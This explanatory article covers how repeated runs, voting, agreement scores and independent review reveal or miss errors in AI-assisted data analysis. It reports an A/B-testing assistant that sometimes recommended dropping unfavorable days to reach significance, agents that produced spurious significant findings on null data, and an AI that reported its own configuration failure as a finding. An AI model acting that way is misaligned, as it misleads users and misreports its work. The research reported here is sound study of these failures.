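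Voting is more effective with the same five runs. It cuts the overall error rate from 19% to just over 10%, because the right answer almost always wins on questions the model reads correctly. More runs can't bring the rate below 10%, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time on the questions it misreads.

If the model becomes more careful but keeps misreading the same questions, agreement becomes less informative. Suppose each run now gets only 2% of the questions it reads correctly wrong. A single answer is then wrong about 11.8% of the time and five matching answers about 10.9% of the time, so the extra runs give the user almost no more reason to trust the answer.

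Many misreadings fall between these extremes and appear in only some runs. Voting can make these more likely to determine the final answer. If Alex uses "items" to mean products, but the assistant takes it to mean units in 70% of runs and products in the rest, a single run has a 70% chance of misleading him and a majority vote over five runs has an 84% chance.

Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence than agreement, because if a question has one right answer, two different results cannot both be correct. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to derive a lower limit on the error rate. Let E be the chance that one run is wrong and I the chance that two runs differ. The chance that at least one of two runs is wrong is at most E + E, so I ≤ 2E. If two runs differ 30% of the time, at least 15% of runs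 must be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each of many short coding tasks. The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where the model made errors (69% on one benchmark and 66% on the other). On the rest, they agreed despite the errors. Writing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points. Treating disagreement as a sign of error also assumes that there is one right answer, which an open-ended analysis may not have.

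### Voting helps weaker models most

Borchmann and Wydmuch tested a form of voting on BIRD. They picked the query whose result was most similar to the other queries' results, with partial credit for tables that overlap. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by a single run and by a vote over 30 runs. The last column shows the percentage of questions that at least one of ten runs got right, which is the highest score possible by choosing among those ten.

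| | One run | Vote over 30 runs | At least one of ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 44.1 | 54.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.6 | 62.1 | 70.9 |

The smallest model nearly doubled its accuracy, while GPT-4o gained 1.3 points. In most cases, three runs were enough to show some improvement, and 15 balanced accuracy and cost well. But GPT-4o got 38% of the questions wrong in every one of its first ten runs, so voting among those runs could not have corrected them.

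Voting also reduced some kinds of mistake more than others. For the model DeepSeek Coder, it cut references to wrong or nonexistent tables and columns by 40%, but mistakes in query logic by only 11%. This fits the two-error calculation if a model tends to invent a different column name each time but repeats the same faulty logic. Alex's problem is closer to a logic mistake.

Kakkar and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. They trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to write and test database queries. Choosing answers by vote across 16 runs raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68.5% to 70.7% and the larger model's from 73.7% to 74.1%. The smaller model wrote an average of 6.3 different queries per question in 16 attempts, and the larger one wrote 3.4. When the larger model could not solve a question, most of its attempts produced the same wrong query. On about 23% of questions,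 none of its 16 attempts matched the reference answer, partly because some reference answers in the BIRD benchmark are wrong.

A small average gain can also hide losses on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science questions. Voting raised one model's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of a right answer on most questions. Voting picks the most common answer, so if a model gets a question right on 30% of runs but gives one wrong answer more often, its accuracy on that question can drop to almost 0%.

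### How often matching answers are right

In October 2026, Venkat and Anjali published the most detailed test on data questions. They founded Numberz.ai, a company whose software answers questions about an organization's records. The software gives each answer a confidence score, then shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. The score combined several checks, including whether the tables exist, whether the numbers in the text appear in the results and whether repeated runs agree. The founders had weighted the checks by judgment and wanted to know whether the score worked.

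GPT-5.1 answered every question in BIRD and Spider five times. The user would see the first answer, and the other four served only to measure agreement. Nearly all of the score's ability to separate right from wrong answers came from this agreement. Most of that ability was lost because any unsupported remark in the accompanying commentary lowered the score, even when the answer was right.

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a new rule called agreement-first. An answer passes if at least four of the five runs match and no other check flags a problem. The software adds a warning if three match and withholds the answer if two or fewer do. The other checks can only lower an answer's score. They designed the rule using the first BIRD run and finalized it before collecting any Spider answers. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

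| | Share of answers right | Original score | Agreement alone | Agreement-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 72.9% | 0.624 | 0.721 | 0.730 |
| BIRD, second run | 82.5% | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.755 |
| Spider | 92.6% | 0.566 | 0.749 | 0.725 |

On Spider, 92.6% of all answers were right, compared with 95.7% of those that passed the agreement-first rule, so the rule lowered the risk of error from 7.4% to 4.3%. It passed only 73.6% of answers. Agreement without the extra checks passed 90.4%, and 95.5% of those were right. The extra checks removed 166 answers from the passing group, and 157 of them were correct.

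The counts Venkat and Anjali report also allow agreement between runs to be treated like any other self-check. The table below assumes that this check flags an answer when three or fewer of the five runs match.

| | BIRD, second run | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of error before the check | 17% | 7% |
| Detection rate | 57% | 45% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 7% |
| Risk of error when four or five runs match | 10% | 4.5% |
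| Risk of error when three or fewer match | 41% | 35% |

So agreement roughly halves the risk of a wrong answer on BIRD and lowers it by about 40% on Spider. Low agreement is a good reason to look again, even though more than half of the answers it flags are right. But on Spider, 40 of the 73 wrong answers appeared in at least four runs. The Spider percentages are also imprecise, because 73 wrong answers is fewer than the 100 Venkat and Anjali had decided they needed.

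*DeepEye-SQL* (2025), a paper on a system that votes among database queries, reports a correlation of 0.954 between the share of votes and accuracy on BIRD, which suggests a much closer link. A correlation that high almost certainly compares averages for groups of questions. Accuracy can rise steadily from group to group even when many individual answers with strong support are wrong.

Five runs cost about five times as much as one. On BIRD, they took a median of 17.8 seconds per question when the software ran them in parallel. Someone using a chat window has to open five conversations and upload the file to each.

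### Who decides which answers are right

All these percentages depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. The usual rule compares the results with those of a reference query, and it accepted only 54.2% of GPT-5.1's answers in the first BIRD run. Venkat and Anjali considered this rule too strict because, for example, it rejects an answer that gives names instead of ID numbers. It also relies on reference queries that are sometimes wrong.

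They had GPT-5.4 judge the answers instead, giving it the reference query and its result, and it judged 72.9% to be right. They later had to rebuild the grading prompt, after which the model accepted 82.6% of largely the same answers. Two people independently checked ten Spider answers and agreed with the model on all ten, but ten is too few to establish that its grading is reliable. Under the usual strict rule, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.65 on Spider and 0.69 on BIRD. It still beat the company's original score in every comparison, but its advantage over guessing was smaller.

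Liu, Qiao and colleagues drew 50 queries per question from models specialized in SQL. They used the size of the largest group to decide when to answer, with a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. Two SQL experts then judged the answers without knowing how the automatic tests had graded them. By their judgment, one model gave wrong answers to 20.0% of questions and another to 17.2%. The automatic tests had accepted many wrong queries that happened to return the expected table from the benchmark's own database.

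The researchers also found that agreement scores looked better in all 16 comparisons when they used the same database to group the queries and to grade them. A query that counts orders and one that counts products can land in the same group because they both return 2, and the grader will then mark both correct for the same reason. Many published figures for agreement in text-to-SQL may therefore be too favorable.

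### Mistakes that every run repeats

Venkat and Anjali give an example of a mistake that repeated runs would probably miss. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organization stopped filling in the location column years ago and now uses the first characters of each site's identifier to indicate the state. The query still runs without error and correctly counts the rows that name the state. The example is illustrative, but they say it follows a pattern they have seen in practice.

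They also describe a trial of their software at a government organization, where a user asked how many pounds of water the organization used each year. The model answered 329,949 pounds for 2024, which it got by using storage reports to add up the weight of products that list water as an ingredient. It did the same in repeated runs. An expert at the organization explained that "used" meant the weight of the water itself in the products handed out. With that definition, the model returned 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods and nobody has independently checked the second, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the error. But the user could not have learned from five matching answers that the model had the wrong definition.

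The company's other checks caught errors much more reliably when the researchers planted them. Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and introduced eight kinds of mistake, with 60 examples of each. Automatic checks caught every invented table, bad join, placeholder value and altered number. The other four kinds needed a model to judge them, and the software withheld 70% to 90% of those answers, including 75% of those with a wrong calculation, such as swapping a plain count for a count of distinct values.

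Those percentages overstate how well the software detects planted errors, because it had already withheld about a third or more of the same answers before anyone altered them. Using the same score, the software withheld only 43.7% of GPT-5.1's own wrong answers in the first BIRD run. Planted errors often leave an obvious mismatch, such as a table that doesn't exist, while the model's own errors tend to be plausible choices that fit the rest of the answer. Studies that plant errors are therefore likely to report higher detection rates than users would get.

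### Agreement compared with asking a model to judge

Alex could ask a model how likely the answer is to be right instead of repeating the question. Results differ between text-to-SQL studies on which method works better. In the table, "agreement" means the share of runs with the same result, and both columns give the AUROC.

| | Model that wrote the queries | Benchmark | Agreement | Same model as judge |
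|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkat and Anjali | GPT-5.1 | BIRD, first run | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | GPT-5.1 | BIRD, second run | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-5.1 | Spider | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Richardson | GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | Spider | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The last two rows come from *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026), which compared seven confidence measures that need only a model's output, across four older models. Agreement between results was the best measure in every case. Asking the model to judge its query true or false, or to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, did little better than guessing.

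Richardson found the opposite with the same model and benchmark. He drew eight queries per question, and the judge scored higher than agreement, whether he measured agreement by the queries' results (0.61) or by their exact text (0.675). Stronger judges scored higher still, with 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The studies used different prompts and scored the judge's replies differently. Richardson, for example, used the probability that the model gave to the word "YES", which ranks answers more finely than the plain yes or no that a person in a chat window gets.

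Agreement was weakest on Richardson's simpler queries, where the model was often wrong in the same way every time. There, exact-text agreement scored 0.64 and GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.76. Neither method did well on questions that, like Alex's, require removing duplicates. Only 32% of those queries were correct, and agreement scored 0.58 and the judge 0.64. Richardson also found no level of agreement above which at most 40% of the answers were wrong. More than half of all his queries were wrong, so a better model might have produced a usable threshold.

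Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. Venkat and Anjali averaged the agreement score and GPT-5.1's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, which raised the AUROC to 0.77 on both BIRD runs and 0.84 on Spider. Much of that gain may come from habits the models share, since GPT-5.1 judged its own answers and another OpenAI model decided which were correct. When the researchers graded by matching results instead, GPT-5.1's estimate did worse than agreement in all three tests, and the average improved on agreement by at most 0.03.

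Entezari Maleki and colleagues got their best results, up to 0.83 on BIRD, from the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of a query while writing it. Ordinary chat assistants don't display these probabilities, so their users have to rely on repeated answers or the model's assessment of its own answer.

### Stronger models still repeat some errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether self-consistent errors go away as models grow. They gave trivia and science questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones,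 and sometimes slightly more.

They then tested four types of error detection on four models. A method based on agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent, but between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse, when they were self-consistent. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has full agreement, so no right answer can rank above it, and any with less than full agreement rank below it.

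Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with scores from 0.53 to 0.75, but it also did worse on them than on inconsistent errors. Different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors.

The models in this test are now old, and the questions were about facts, where a model may repeat a misconception from its training text, which is a different kind of mistake from misreading a column. Later studies have tested newer models, but still mostly on exam questions.

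Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course, with 50 runs per question. On hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of runs on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but that answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only four options, and part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but not more accurate.

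Most current assistants reason at length before answering, which Ding did not test. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. He ran each problem eight times in each mode and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if a model gives the wrong answers 5, 5, 5 and 3, three of the six pairs match, so the measure is 0.5.

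Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of math problems, the measure rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The increase was about as large when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong in both modes, so it wasn't just because the problems the model still got wrong with reasoning were the hardest ones.

But reasoning also made the models much more accurate. They were wrong on more than half of the runs for 37% of problems without reasoning, and for only 14% with it. The two effects roughly canceled out when Althoubi measured how much voting helped. If a reasoning model gives Alex the same answer five times, that answer is more likely to be right than one from the same model without reasoning. But if it is wrong, further runs are less likely to show it.

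## What to do when repeated runs disagree

If a question has one right answer, two different results mean that at least one run is wrong. But many analyses leave choices open, such as which records to keep, how to treat missing values or which statistical model to fit. Two careful analysts can choose differently for good reasons. When Alex's runs disagree, he has to find out why before he can choose an answer, and he can't do that by taking a majority vote.

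### Why two runs can differ

Repeated runs can disagree because of a mistake, an unclear question or a choice with several defensible options. The table shows an example of each for the returns analysis. The first and last are invented.

| Reason for the split | Example | What Alex should do |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | One run includes October orders | Discard that result |
| An unclear question | Some runs count units and others count products | Say which he meant |
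| An open choice | A returned order has no date, so some runs keep it and others drop it | Report both results |

More runs would show only how often the model takes each route, so they can't tell Alex which of these reasons applies.

### One task, 480 attempts

Instructions often leave more open than the person writing them realizes. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were 3,718 real records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with the usual inconsistent names and missing values. The task had five steps:

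1. Combine 12 yearly files into one.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had already held the same position in the same organization.
3. For each organization and year, calculate the share of appointments that were reappointments.
4. Fit a regression to see whether that share changes with the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart of the result.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. Each received the steps in one prompt or split across five, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Ten runs of each combination made 480 attempts, although GPT-5-mini accepted only its default temperature.

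Splitting the task into five prompts made the models less likely to finish, because one failed step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 finished every attempt with one prompt but none with five, because it mishandled a file path at step 2. When the models did finish, their output almost always had the right columns, the right data types and values in a sensible range, so checking these would rarely reveal a problem.

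The numbers differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to pick the most likely words. The regression slopes varied in size and sign and fell into distinct clusters. Cui and Alexander attribute the clusters mainly to data preparation. Some models left out files or read the years differently. Some sorted tied records in a different order, which changed the appointment that counted as a person's first. Some kept the 1.5% of records with no organization, and others dropped them. The models' output matched a human analyst's least often at steps 2 and 3, before the regression.

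Most attempts reached the same broad conclusion as the human analyst, that there was no clear relationship. A few of the one-prompt attempts gave results that a reader could take as statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance if no relationship exists. At least on this dataset, the choices often changed the estimates but rarely changed the conclusion. The human analysis was only one reasonable version, so an attempt that differed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. The models wrote their code without seeing any errors or intermediate results, unlike an assistant that can run code and revise it. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the whole distribution of results.

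### When the conclusion reverses

Agents that can run and revise their code disagree too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs of agents built on four models. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else itself. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The others concerned the relationship between AI assistance and programming time, and between television news and political views.

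Another model read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious flaws, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. Even among these, the estimated effect of television news ranged from negative to positive, and runs often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods, ways of measuring uncertainty and ways of combining survey years.

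Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from expressing skepticism about the hypothesis to openly demanding the strongest possible support for it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Most of the difference came from telling it to search for support. The reviewing model rejected more than half of the runs with that instruction, which reduced the difference but did not remove it.

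Almost all of the disagreement between runs can come from how they define one measure. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, asked 150 Claude agents to measure yearly trends in the trading of a large stock fund from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both can be correct because the share price also changed. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates, and agents that made the same choice got nearly the same number.

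"Volume" is ambiguous here, as "items" was in Alex's question, and a vote would not have settled which meaning to use. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, but 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI's models did. A majority of the Claude agents would therefore report that volume rose, while a majority of the OpenAI agents would use the number of shares, which fell. On more clearly defined questions, the two companies' models agreed closely. For example, their median estimates of the trend in volatility were 3.1% and 2.9% a year.

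### Human analysts disagree as well

The soccer data come from a 2018 study in which 29 teams of researchers tested the same hypothesis, and 20 of them found statistically significant evidence of bias. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues compared those teams with agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex. The agents answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and three data scientists placed the 29 human reports on the same scale. Scores were above 50 for 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses.

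The averages don't show that the agents' scores clustered tightly around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the question and the data, but repeated runs may not cover the full range of reasonable answers. In Gao and Xiao's study, for example, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line.

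*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is more favorable to the agents. It reports that OpenAI's Codex used as wide a variety of methods as human teams, that Claude Code used a wider one, and that both reached conclusions broadly consistent with the human results. The task and the prompt probably affect how much of the range of human analyses a set of runs covers.

Rewolinski and colleagues also tested whether agents could tell a real pattern from noise. They ran the agent 100 times on each of 11 datasets, with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as renamed columns or a suggestion that the answer was yes. They ran it another 100 times on copies with every column shuffled to remove any real relationships. On five datasets, the agent's average answer was yes and its answers clearly differed from those on shuffled data. The other six datasets failed at least one of these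 two checks, but the agent still answered yes in some runs on them.

Asking the agent how stable its answer was did not help much. A supervising agent estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual results, at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

### How to read a split

Alex can learn more from a split by comparing the runs step by step than by counting their answers:

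1. Find the first step at which two runs differ. Later differences may only follow from that one.
2. Name the choice made there, in a sentence that includes each option.
3. Decide whether the question settles the choice, taking into account the purpose of the analysis, the notes on the data and anyone who knows what the terms mean.
4. If it does, put the answer in the prompt and run the analysis again. If it doesn't, report the result for each defensible option.

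The comparison should use the code and its intermediate results, because written reports leave things out. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined 204 of the AI soccer analyses and 19 by human teams, and found that about 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code did not appear in the written report at all. The final verdicts should be compared separately, because two runs can calculate the same numbers and interpret them differently. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, changes to the prompt reversed one agent's verdicts but barely affected its estimates.

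Suppose Alex's file again has 40 orders, and his five runs return 5, 5, 2, 5 and 2. He lines up the row counts and calculations:

| Step | Runs 1, 2 and 4 | Run 3 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in the file | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| November orders | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Returned November orders | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Final calculation | Add up `quantity` | Count different values of `sku` | Count orders |
| Answer | 5 | 2 | 2 |

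The runs agree until the final calculation, so Alex can ignore the filters for now. Alex has to decide whether "items" means units, products or orders. The typed question is ambiguous, but the company wants to know how many products may have quality problems, so the code should count products, which only Run 3 does.

If Alex chose the majority answer, he would get 5, which is wrong for his purpose. The three-to-two split shows only that the model more often takes "items" to mean units, not which meaning the company needs. The warehouse manager could get the same five results, and the majority answer would be right for her.

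Picking 2 because it looks more plausible would also be risky. Alex might save the code from run 5 for next month, even though it counts orders and is right here only by coincidence. He should compare the methods of runs that agree as well as those that disagree.

Alex can now replace his question with "How many different products, counted by `sku`, had at least one November order that was returned to seller?" If new runs still disagree, he can look for another choice that the runs made differently. If he doesn't know the purpose and can't ask anyone, he should report "5 units of 2 products". "Between 2 and 5 items" would suggest uncertainty about one quantity, when the runs measured two different ones.

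Reporting a range makes sense when the quantity is clear but the data can be handled in more than one reasonable way. Suppose the file also contains a returned order for a third product, with no order date. Dropping that order gives 2 products and keeping it gives 3. If nobody can recover the date, Alex can report "2 products, or 3 if the undated order was from November". If both results would lead to the same decision, he only needs to mention the choice briefly.

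Gao and Xiao's experiment suggests that showing the assistant the competing answers and asking which is best can produce agreement for poor reasons. After their agents received written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed how they measured something, but the overall spread of results barely changed. The agents then read the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They appear to have copied the examples without working out which measure was better.

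For a more important analysis, Alex could ask for a list of the choices instead of waiting for repeated runs to reveal them. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the options, another rejects those it can't justify, and a third runs combinations of the rest. They applied it to ten published studies for $28 to $96 each. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used another definition. A reader who knows this can focus on whether the original definition is the right one.

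### Running it again until the answer looks right

Repeated runs are useful for finding choices, but they also make it easy to keep the answer someone wanted. If a result appears in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A result that appears in one run in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in 20. Someone who reruns the analysis until that result appears, then reports only that run, can truthfully say the assistant produced it.

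*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or to find a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the assistant recommended such techniques, including dropping readings from unfavorable days.

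An analyst can also search this way without meaning to mislead anyone. In an example from *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), an analyst first finds a 3% reduction that is not significant. After trying other versions of the analysis with an AI assistant, the analyst limits the data to continuously enrolled members and gets a significant 9% reduction. Each version may sound reasonable, and by default the process leaves no record for an auditor to check.

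A reviewer who sees only the final version of an analysis will often find nothing wrong. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about contested questions, such as whether coffee affects health. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed 40 reports, and in 31 of them most of the experts agreed with the AI reviewer.

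One proposed remedy is for researchers to write down the models, prompts and settings they plan to use, then publish the result of every run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes this for experiments that study how AI agents behave, but the reasoning also applies to data analysis. Planning to use three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

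Vaccaro argues that a plan is more necessary when another experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a result they like. A harder problem is that someone can search first and write the plan afterwards. She would require researchers to disclose their trial runs, which makes cheating riskier but can't prevent it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises the same concern, since anyone can run a released model immediately and repeatedly. It proposes committing to an analysis for a future model instead.

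For everyday work, Alex needs only a short note written before the first run. It can state the question, the purpose and the number of runs, say five. Rewolinski and colleagues found that five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of their 11 datasets reliably, although the two hardest needed more than 50. If Alex decides he needs more runs, he can add them and say so, as long as he keeps the first five.

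Changing the prompt after seeing the answers is acceptable if the purpose of the analysis justifies the change. Alex can test this by asking whether he would still count products if that gave the less welcome number. He might then write in his report that three of five runs counted units and returned 5, that the other two returned 2, and that he specified products because the company was concerned about product quality. He would also report every run he made with the new prompt.

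Even when the number of runs is fixed, an agent can still search for a significant result within a single run. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test at the usual threshold would do so about 5% of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which tests they counted.

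Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on parts of the data to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks strong. They use the difference to correct the reported significance, which brought the rate of false findings close to 5% in their simulations. Most users can't do this in a chat window, but they can ask a precise question instead of asking for something interesting. They can also ask for a list of every analysis the assistant tried, which they should check against the code that ran.

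## Giving the review to a fresh session or a different model

So far, Alex has relied on the model that wrote the analysis to check, explain or repeat it. He could instead give the analysis to a reviewer that had no part in the conversation, such as a fresh session (a new conversation with the same model) or a model from a different company. A second opinion from either is worth little if it repeats the original mistake.

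### What each change removes

A fresh session removes anything in the earlier conversation that might influence the review. For Alex, that includes the neat explanation above the 5, any hint that he doubts the number, and leftovers from earlier questions, such as the single industry that Copilot carried over in Bradshaw's test. It also removes the label marking the answer as the model's own, since that label can make a model less likely to object.

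Useful information disappears too. If Alex mentioned early on that the company was worried about product quality, he has to say so again. A new conversation may also still draw on earlier ones. For example, Claude has a setting that lets it search past chats, as Anthropic mentions in its report on how people check Claude's work.

A model keeps the same habits in a fresh session. If it usually takes "items" to mean units, it will probably do so again, and code that adds up `quantity` will look correct. A model from another company may have different habits because its developers used different training data and methods. It may also be a better or worse reviewer, so if it finds more errors, the reason could be that it is more capable, not that its habits differ. In both cases, the reviewer still needs to be told what Alex wanted to know.

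### What to give the reviewer and what to hold back

Alex can ask for a review of the existing analysis or an independent attempt at the same question. Which one he gets depends on what he shares.

| | Review | Independent attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The question and its purpose | Give | Give |
| The file and a description of its columns | Give | Give |
| The code that ran and its intermediate results | Give | Hold back |
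| The answer | Give | Hold back |
| The assistant's explanation and any earlier all-clear | Hold back | Hold back |
| Who wrote the analysis | Hold back | Hold back |

A reviewer needs the intermediate results because a written conclusion can hide a faulty setup. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer might have caught the error by looking at the settings and the empty outputs, but not from the conclusion alone.

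The explanation and earlier verdicts are better left out, because a reviewer who sees them is more likely to agree with them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot study with several stages of review, in which later reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier ones and simply confirmed them.

For a review, Alex could paste the code and its result into a fresh session, attach the file and write:

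> The question was "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" We want to know how many different products may have quality problems. Each row is one order for one product. Compare every step of the code with the question, its purpose and the data. For each mismatch, quote the line and say how it could change the result. Report mistakes, not style preferences.

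The second sentence probably matters most. With it, a careful reviewer can see that adding up units contradicts the stated purpose. If the fresh session then finds the error, that sentence may be the reason.

If Alex holds back the code and the answer, the reviewer has to do the analysis itself, and Alex can then compare the two results. The first model's reading of "items" can't influence the second attempt. But the comparison only reveals mistakes that change the number, so it would miss code that got 2 by counting returned orders. For an important analysis, Alex can ask for an independent attempt first, then have another fresh session review the original code.

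### Song's experiment with 900 reviews

Song's main experiment compares these kinds of review directly. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece (150 in all): a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, a point that could confuse a reader, and an omission.

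Reviewers then searched every piece for errors under ten conditions, with three runs each, which gave 900 sessions. A program matched the problems they reported to the planted errors by location and keywords. Song scored each review with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

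For example, suppose a piece contains five planted errors, and a review reports ten problems, two of which match planted errors. The review's precision is 20%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 27%. The table shows average percentages for all ten conditions. "Same model" is Claude Opus 4.6.

| Reviewer | What it had | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and piece | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
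| GPT-5.4 | Piece only | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Piece only | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Same model, fresh session | Piece only | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Same model, same conversation | Whole conversation | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Piece only | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and piece | 26.8 | 30.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and piece | 24.0 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
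| Same model, new session as a sub-agent | Request and piece | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Same model, second review in the same conversation | Whole conversation | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |

The fresh session scored slightly higher than the original conversation (28.6% against 27.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage came entirely from the first run, where it scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, while the same-conversation reviews scored 25.7% and 28.6% in their two usable runs. The fresh session also did not include the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

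Only the second review in the same conversation did significantly worse than the fresh session. In that review, the model was told that something might have been missed and that it should focus on parts it had not mentioned before. This instruction may have led it to repeat fewer of its earlier correct findings, but the result is no reason for Alex to keep asking "are you sure there's nothing else?"

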